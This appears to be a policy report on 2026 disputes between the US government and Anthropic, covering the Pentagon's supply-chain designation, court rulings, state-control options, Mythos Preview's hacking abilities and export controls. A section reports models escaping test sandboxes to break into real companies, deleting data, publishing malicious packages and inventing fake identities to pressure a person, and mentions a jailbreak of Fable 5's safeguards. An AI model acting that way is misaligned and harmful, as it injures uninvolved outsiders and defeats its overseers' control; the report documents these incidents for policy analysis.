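| What the secretary must find | A risk of sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national-security system | A risk of sabotage, malicious functions or other manipulation of a product, for instance to deny its use |
| Where a company can challenge it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
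| Outcome for Anthropic | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Section 3252 also requires the secretary to consult procurement officials and state in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must then tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they were inadequate. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

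A section 3252 designation keeps a supplier out of national-security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command of forces or weapons. It applies to subcontractors too, so a firm that builds such a system has to remove Claude from what it delivers. But the section gives the secretary no power over other agencies or over a contractor's unrelated business, so a defence firm could still lawfully use Claude to draft its advertisements.

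Hegseth claimed much more in his post, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute supported a ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The post still led over a hundred corporate customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner switched to a competing model for a civilian contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

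Contractors have reasons to do more than the law requires. Finding every place where Claude has contributed to a product is expensive, and the Pentagon can decline to renew a contract without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A narrow legal ban can therefore lead contractors to stop using Anthropic's products even where the law allows them, without any official having to defend a broader ban in court.

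### Two courts, two answers

The district court in California suspended all the measures on 26 March, though it left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during an active conflict, according to the litigation database Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a statement reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* (2026).

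In its final ruling on 27 August, the district court found that section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. It also found that Hegseth had not followed the required procedure. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence.

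The facts in Michael's analysis were also wrong. He had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but a model installed on the Pentagon's systems does not change, Anthropic cannot access it, and the department tests each new version before using it. The government dropped the claim during the case and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. The court concluded that officials had punished the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Michael's analysis had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk level had risen.

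A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news blog Bot Mutiny, describes the opinion in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the act does not require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do each time it trains a new version, and that the military needs new versions because it cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber". *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the majority as saying that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". The majority also held that the lack of advance notice did not matter in the end because Anthropic had since argued its case to Hegseth and lost.

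The two laws have different definitions, so they can produce different results, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of section 3252. The courts' views on motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy. That is plausible for the exclusion the D.C. Circuit was reviewing, which covered only the Pentagon's own supply chain. The California court was also reviewing a ban across the whole government and a boycott by every defence contractor. Anger at a public critic explains those wider measures much better than a disagreement over one department's contract does.

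The September ruling gives the Pentagon power over far more companies than Anthropic. Every frontier developer shapes its models through training and releases new versions. If that ability, together with a refusal of terms the secretary considers essential, is enough for a designation, any of them could receive one. Judge Karen Henderson similarly argued in her dissent that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" more narrowly, as requiring deliberate deception, because the words around it in the statute describe sabotage.

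Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In late November the request was still pending and the designation under the 2018 act was in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In August Axios expected the government to appeal against its defeat in California (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

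### May a supplier limit what the military does?

The government argues that the elected president and the officials he appoints have the democratic authority to decide, within the law, how the military fights. In its view, a supplier that forbids something the law allows takes part of that decision for itself. A developer could also train its views into the next version of its model, so that the model itself enforces what was previously a contractual restriction. The government concludes that it must be free to keep such a supplier out of its systems, including the parts that other contractors provide.

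Anthropic accepts the starting point, and Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Whether a usage limit takes such a decision away from the military depends on how the limit works. A military that agrees in advance to buy a product with limits has made its own choice. But Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If a commander had to make that call during an operation, the company would have a veto in practice. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government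 produced no evidence that anyone had tried to stop it.

The claim about training is true of every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and the only difference it could identify was that it trusted Anthropic less. Lack of trust is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to make the housing and veterans' agencies stop using Claude too.

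Anthropic's argument starts from the principle that a seller is free to decide what to sell and on what terms, especially when it knows where its product fails. A buyer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, and Hegseth said that he had many other vendors. The Pentagon could also use its normal purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems, with Anthropic's help. On this view, the designation added only punishment. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could simply not buy the model if it didn't meet the government's needs.

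Subcontractors complicate this argument. Other firms build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still be using Claude. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. The California court thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors and noted that Michael's analysis did not mention the problem.

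Going elsewhere also works only while another good supplier accepts the terms. If the few companies at the frontier all insisted on the same two limits, the military would have to accept them or use worse models, and private firms really would be setting policy. Anthropic has a stronger case for its limit on weapons than for its limit on surveillance, because a manufacturer knows better than the buyer whether its product is too unreliable for a weapon. The objection that surveillance law is out of date is a political judgement, even if it is correct, and Congress could settle it by changing the law.

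### What the Defense Production Act allows

The designation let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it did not give the Pentagon what it had asked for, Claude without the two limits. In theory, the Defense Production Act could have provided that. The Act's main powers go well beyond the reporting duty that Order 14110 had based on it. The government can issue a priority order, which requires a company to accept a contract needed for national defence and fill it before its other orders, or an allocation order, which directs who receives materials, services and facilities.

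In AI, a priority order could put the Pentagon first in the queue for a model or for time on a data centre's chips. Allocation could go further, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the government might reserve so much computing power for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalising the industry without taking over any company. She adds that the government's ability to do this in practice is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

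Hegseth threatened to use the act on 24 February but did not, so no court has decided whether it could have removed Anthropic's limits. A priority order is a doubtful way to remove them, since it is meant to move a buyer up the queue, not to change the seller's terms. The Commerce Department's regulations under the act let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term, and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude to anyone. The government could reasonably have replied to the second argument that the model would be the same without the limits, since they existed only in the contract.

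The California court thought the threat undermined the designation, because using the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. A supplier can be both, and a government has most reason to compel one that is essential but unreliable. But the government had told the court that Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own model. If Hegseth had believed that in February, forcing the company to supply the military would have made little sense.

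### Buying shares and taking over companies

Governments can also gain influence over a company by owning part of it. The American precedent in computing is Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy a 10% stake in the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The deal gave the government little say in how Intel is run, because it received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

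President Trump and other officials have favoured taking stakes in AI companies, which would cost much more than the Intel deal. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*. At that valuation, a 10% stake would cost $38 billion, more than four times as much as the Intel deal, and a bare majority would cost over $190 billion. The government could instead ask for shares in return for contracts, permits or help with power supply, but that would be the kind of leverage it used against Anthropic.

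A "golden share" is cheaper and gives more control. It lets its holder veto certain decisions, regardless of how much of the company they own. The US government obtained one in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy US Steel, and can veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over releasing a model. Unlike ordinary shares, it would not lose value if the government, acting as regulator, delayed a profitable release.

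In a full nationalisation, the government would take over a whole company. In a partial one, it might take a controlling stake, or only the model weights and the unit that does military work. The president probably could not do either alone. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for private property it takes.

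*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that a government can gain independence more simply, by holding a model's weights, because the supplier then can't withdraw the model or change the terms. This is true of the model it already has, but not of later versions. The Pentagon was already running copies of Claude that Anthropic could not switch off, and it still depended on the company for the next version. To escape that dependence, a state also needs researchers, chips and data, and researchers can resign if the state takes over their company.

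### A single project run by the state

The most complete form of state control would be a single national project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to ask what would make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is likely or desirable.

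Security is a strong argument for centralising. RAND has found that, without help from their own government, developers may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing their model weights. A single project would also end the race between American companies, so its leaders could stop for a safety problem without losing customers to a domestic competitor. And governments, not private firms, led the development of nuclear weapons, which had comparable strategic importance.

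Each of these arguments has limits. A government can help guard a private company's weights without owning the company. The race with China would continue after the domestic one ended, and a project founded to win it would face great pressure not to pause. Rival states might respond to the project with sabotage or military threats. A single project also gives whoever controls it a very powerful technology with no competitor to check them. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a careless or insecure project could harm national security more than private development would.

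She proposes that the project keep testing whether researchers can control systems more intelligent than people, stay ready to give up the race if they can't, and plan from the start for what happens if it succeeds. Her seven safety features are:

- **Reporting:** Technical teams would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. Urgent warnings would go through a channel like CRITIC, a US intelligence alert system that in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.
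- **Pauses:** Fixed risk thresholds would stop the work, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency halt.
- **A board:** Technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the training of a new model or an expansion of what a system is allowed to do.
- **Audits:** Internal auditors would check how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
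- **A geopolitics division:** This group would follow rivals' progress and plan for crises such as stolen weights, military threats or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
- **Verification:** Researchers would develop ways to check that countries were obeying an international agreement to limit AI.
- **Automated research:** The board would set limits on using AI to speed up the project's own research.

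Several of these features depend on people inside the project being able to say no, so Hastings-Woodhouse also asks for a formal dissent channel, whose representatives would keep objectors' identities secret, and for stronger whistleblower protections. The dispute with Anthropic gives reason to doubt that these protections would hold. Anthropic had other customers, good lawyers and the freedom to criticise the government in public, and officials still treated its objections as hostility. An engineer with a security clearance would have none of these advantages and could not tell the public what the objection was about. The board would be in a stronger position only if Congress gave it powers that the president could not override. Congress would have to do so before the project began, when the pressure to move quickly would be greatest.

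## Spring 2026: models that can hack and the case for state control

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company. The dispute with the Pentagon concerned what one customer could do with a model, while Mythos Preview raised the broader question of who should have access to a model that could break into much of the world's software.

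The US administration had spent 2025 removing rules on AI. By early May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described an "urgent debate" in Silicon Valley and the White House about how to keep models that can hack away from people who would misuse them. Some officials who took up the issue had little background in technology policy. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that small banks' worries about cyberattacks drew in Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

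### The espionage campaign of 2025

Governments already had evidence that attackers could make serious use of a commercial model. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude, and its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The Verge's *Hackers use Anthropic's AI model Claude once again* reported that the group used Claude to automate roughly 30 attacks on companies and governments, and that AI did up to 80 or 90% of the work. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, Fortune, 2025).

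These figures come from Anthropic, which could see the group's requests because the model ran as a hosted service. The hackers used an ordinary commercial product, several months before any model could reliably turn a software flaw into a working attack.

### What Mythos Preview could do

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner didn't intend. Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this advance as one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting the model.

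*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. In one test, the models tried to write exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded each crash on a five-step scale, with complete control of the program at the top. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own test, which simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

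| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working exploits for the Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Fully patched programs taken over completely | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

The model also reduced the skill an attacker needs. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw and had a working exploit the next morning. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding and reasoning, so any developer that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at hacking.

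*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from AISI, is the most useful outside check. Mythos Preview completed the whole simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. But the simulated network had no staff defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

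In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that estimate, Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend predicted for November. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

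The evidence on finding flaws is much weaker. At 21 large organisations, serious vulnerabilities recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 level. But spending on the search also rose steeply, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of these flaws an older model would have found with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited internet software that its maintainers had reportedly already checked with several AI scanners. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that weaker models inside purpose-built systems have sometimes outperformed stronger ones.

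The security expert Bruce Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejecting the claim that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models and calling the project "a fantastic PR move". But his criticism doesn't apply to Anthropic's claim about exploits, which turn flaws into attacks. A British government institute and several benchmarks showed a large improvement there.

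### Who got access, and who chose them

Anthropic chose which defenders to share Mythos Preview with through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and other maintainers of critical software also joined. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

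The US government soon had a say in the membership. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to 120 companies, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The White House reportedly objected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve them. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the company replied that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing new members with the government.

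On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after working with partners and US officials for several weeks. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more specific criterion for membership than the April announcement did, which is that a successful attack on the member's code could be catastrophic. For most of the new members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Leicht says the White House stopped the expansion, but "delayed" is more accurate because the final group was larger than the one officials had opposed. Anthropic consulted the White House even though no law gave it a veto.

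OpenAI restricted uses more than it restricted the model. It released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that refuse many hacking requests, and relaxed them for people it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- **Ordinary users** got the standard safeguards.
- **Verified defenders** could use the model for work such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works.
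- **A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure** could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, for authorised attacks on their own systems. They faced stronger identity checks and closer monitoring.

In August OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme, which works through security and consulting firms such as CrowdStrike, Cisco, IBM and Accenture. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), these firms use the models on their customers' behalf but can't pass on access. OpenAI decides which of the firms that apply are a good fit. Mboizi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that in September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access and support over six months.

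Anthropic selected organisations mainly by how much damage would follow if their software failed, while OpenAI looked at who the user was and whether they had permission to test the system in question. OpenAI's approach can reach far more defenders, but it relies on identity checks and filters working every time. In October Anthropic moved closer to that approach, with three tiers of access that security teams could apply for.

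### Models that attacked real companies during tests

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during hacking tests. In these tests, a model typically has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual safeguards switched off.

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July. While trying to complete a test, its models had escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal investigation found OpenAI's training may have accidentally reinforced some of this behaviour.

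Anthropic disclosed four incidents, the earliest from January. In each, an outside partner had mistakenly left the test connected to the internet. In one, Claude confused a real company with the fictional target, copied its user data and deleted records. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was not. The company's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

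Meta confirmed a similar break-in on 5 August, also after a configuration error, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Gemini reportedly took no information, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026). Google acknowledged the break-ins only after a newspaper had reported them, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised Google for staying quiet for months.

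These incidents added a new issue to the debate about access, because both companies' access schemes assume that the danger comes from the user. In these cases, the users were the developers and their contractors, and no outsider had tried to misuse anything.

### Deliberate misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted deliberate attempts to misuse commercial models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attempts fell into seven areas, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

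These cases show that people kept trying to use a hosted model for attacks after the 2025 espionage campaign became public. Anthropic could describe only the operations it caught, so the cases do not establish how common such misuse was or whether it was increasing.

### The case for state control

The argument for state control has four premises. If a model helps someone attack a hospital or a bank, most of the harm falls on people who had no part in building, selling or using it. Developers compete to release first, so each has a reason to spend less on security than the public would want. Only states have both the intelligence to judge the threat and the legal power to bind every developer. And a developer that acts responsibly by choice can later choose to stop.

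Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* presents much of the case for state control. It supports Anthropic's decision in April but argues that no government could have required it, and that the next developer could choose a broad, rapid release. It proposes that regulators test models before release, much as bank supervisors use stress tests, and have the power to pause a release if the risk is unacceptable. Developers could still train and refine their models without permission.

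### Harm to outsiders

The testing incidents are strong evidence for the premise that models can harm outsiders, since Hugging Face and the other companies had not agreed to take part in any test. Developers lose reputation and may face lawsuits when their models cause harm, but these losses do not reflect the full harm to everyone who relies on the software under attack.

Sceptics reply that the danger is exaggerated, and they have some evidence. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several early tests, and its general release did not lead to a catastrophe. But Epoch AI found that some of those comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models. OpenAI had also released GPT-5.5 with safeguards, so the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of what would happen without them.

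The objection weakens predictions of disaster, but it does much less to weaken Epoch AI's more moderate conclusion that general access to such abilities would force defenders to patch much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. A government can have reason to act on that conclusion without expecting a catastrophe.

### Competition and basic security

The evidence that competition leads developers to neglect security is mixed. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face, and reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos Preview emerged within weeks of its announcement. But Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, which a company concerned only with beating its rivals would be unlikely to do.

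AISI is a useful comparison because it has no products to sell. In July it tested models with open internet access and their hacking safeguards switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations, in ten of 122 test runs. In the most serious case, a model invented fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The institute admitted that it had not reconsidered its rules on internet access quickly enough as models improved. Since a government laboratory made this mistake, competition cannot fully explain similar mistakes at companies, and part of the problem is that models improved faster than their testers expected.

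A different objection is that ordinary security failures matter more than access to frontier models. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that much real-world harm comes from flaws that software makers have already disclosed and patched, because many users have not yet installed the patches. A patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Finding more flaws does little good if nobody repairs them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

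This is a good objection to centring policy on access control. A government that wants fewer break-ins might achieve more by paying open-source maintainers and requiring critical services to install updates quickly. But these measures also need public money or legal force, so the objection changes what the state should do more than whether it should act. Better exploit-writing models also shorten the time users have to install a patch, which makes slowing attackers' access to those models more valuable.

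### How long a lead would last

If open-weight models soon match the restricted ones, attackers can download models as capable as those Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to sell them and, as Leicht points out, remove any safeguards with further training. In June, Anthropic expected that many other developers would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and that some might release them without adequate safeguards.

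Access control therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in open-source software alone, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. If those checks took about three months, checking the rest at the same pace would take seven or eight more, and maintainers would still have to write the patches. A lead of six to 12 months is close to what defenders need just to deal with the flaws Mythos Preview had already found. A temporary restriction can be very useful, but losing even a few months of it would be a serious setback.

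Private restrictions can preserve the lead only while every developer with a comparable model cooperates. A national law could stop a company from publishing dangerous weights, but only within that country's jurisdiction. Restrictions on Mythos Preview do not affect attackers who use open-weight models. The objection is therefore stronger against long-term control by one country than against a short delay for a model with no open equivalent.

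### Skill, intelligence and legal power

Leicht expects states to take control of frontier AI but doubts that intelligence agencies have the skill to use it well. He also worries that once important facts are classified, an agency can insist that only its own staff understand the danger, and nobody outside can check. He would rather give much of the work to independent evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research, which examined what went wrong at OpenAI. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its incidents.

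AISI's record suggests that a government can acquire the skill. Outsiders learned more about Mythos Preview's limits from AISI's test than from Anthropic's announcement. AISI also shut down its faulty tests within an hour of the first alarm, while Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. But AISI is a specialised civilian body, so its performance is weak evidence of how well a spy agency would do the same job.

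The claim that only states hold the relevant intelligence is wrong as stated. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign from its own customers' activity, which governments can't normally see. Governments know things that companies don't, especially about foreign hacking groups and weak points in critical infrastructure, so each needs the other's information. The claim about legal power is much stronger, because Project Glasswing could restrict only Anthropic's models and no company can order a competitor to delay a release.

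### Promises that can be withdrawn

Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, then held back Mythos Preview in April. These decisions show that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. But outsiders can't rely on that caution, because those who benefited from the April restriction had no way to keep it in place.

A president can revoke an executive order as quickly as a company can change its policy. President Biden's order requiring reports on large training runs lasted less than 15 months before his successor revoked it. Statutes are harder to undo, so the unreliability of private promises is an argument for legislation in particular. In spring 2026, several bills on frontier models had stalled in Congress, and the administration's June order against Anthropic's models relied on an existing export law.

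## June 2026: export controls reach AI models

The June order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress wrote for goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The US government had never before used export law to decide who could send prompts to an AI model on an American server.

### How export control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to sell something abroad first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the buyer and the buyer's intended use. Most everyday goods need no licence for most countries. If a sale needs one, the company applies to BIS, and the State, Defense and Energy departments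 also review the application.

The regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which means information, such as a blueprint or a manufacturing process, needed to develop, produce or use another item. Emailing a controlled blueprint abroad is an export. Showing it to a foreign engineer in Texas can be one too, because the regulations treat letting a foreign person see controlled technology or source code in the United States as sending it to the country they come from. This is called a deemed export. Foreign persons include companies incorporated abroad and most people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents (green card holders), so an engineer on a work visa counts.

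BIS must publish a rule to add an item to the control list, but it can act much faster with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that other departments do not necessarily review the letters as they do licence applications.

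### From chips to model weights

Before June 2026, American export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. In August 2022 BIS wrote to Nvidia and AMD requiring licences to sell their best AI chips to China. On 7 October it published rules for the whole industry, which also covered chipmaking equipment. The rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia soon offered China a chip with the same computing speed but slower connections, so in October 2023 BIS changed the limits to cover it.

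In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world, set caps for many countries, and put model weights on the control list for the first time. The new entry covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's 2023 order, but excluded open-weight models. It would have required a licence to send a weights file to many destinations, but it did not cover use of a hosted model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it declined to enforce it in the meantime. A year later, when Commerce turned its attention to Anthropic, BIS was not enforcing any control-list entry for AI models or their weights.

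Meanwhile, the US government both tightened and loosened its chip controls. In April 2025 BIS required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. That summer the administration agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the government received 25%. In November 2026 Commerce issued an interim final rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

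The administration had also started a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that its willingness to withdraw the best American models from foreign users so abruptly showed that decision makers no longer cared about the programme's strategy (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

### From release to shutdown

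Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

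Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

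On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials during a call about another matter that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day and added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a shutdown would hurt Amazon too.

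Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, White House adviser David Sacks later wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the administration acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Anthropic's officials told the government that the jailbreak was simple and that people could get the same results from other models.

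Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg later published it, and *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026) reproduces its main sentence. Anthropic needed an individual licence "until further notice" to export either model to any destination or provide it to any foreign person, wherever they were. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited a risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but did not explain the risk or how officials had assessed it.

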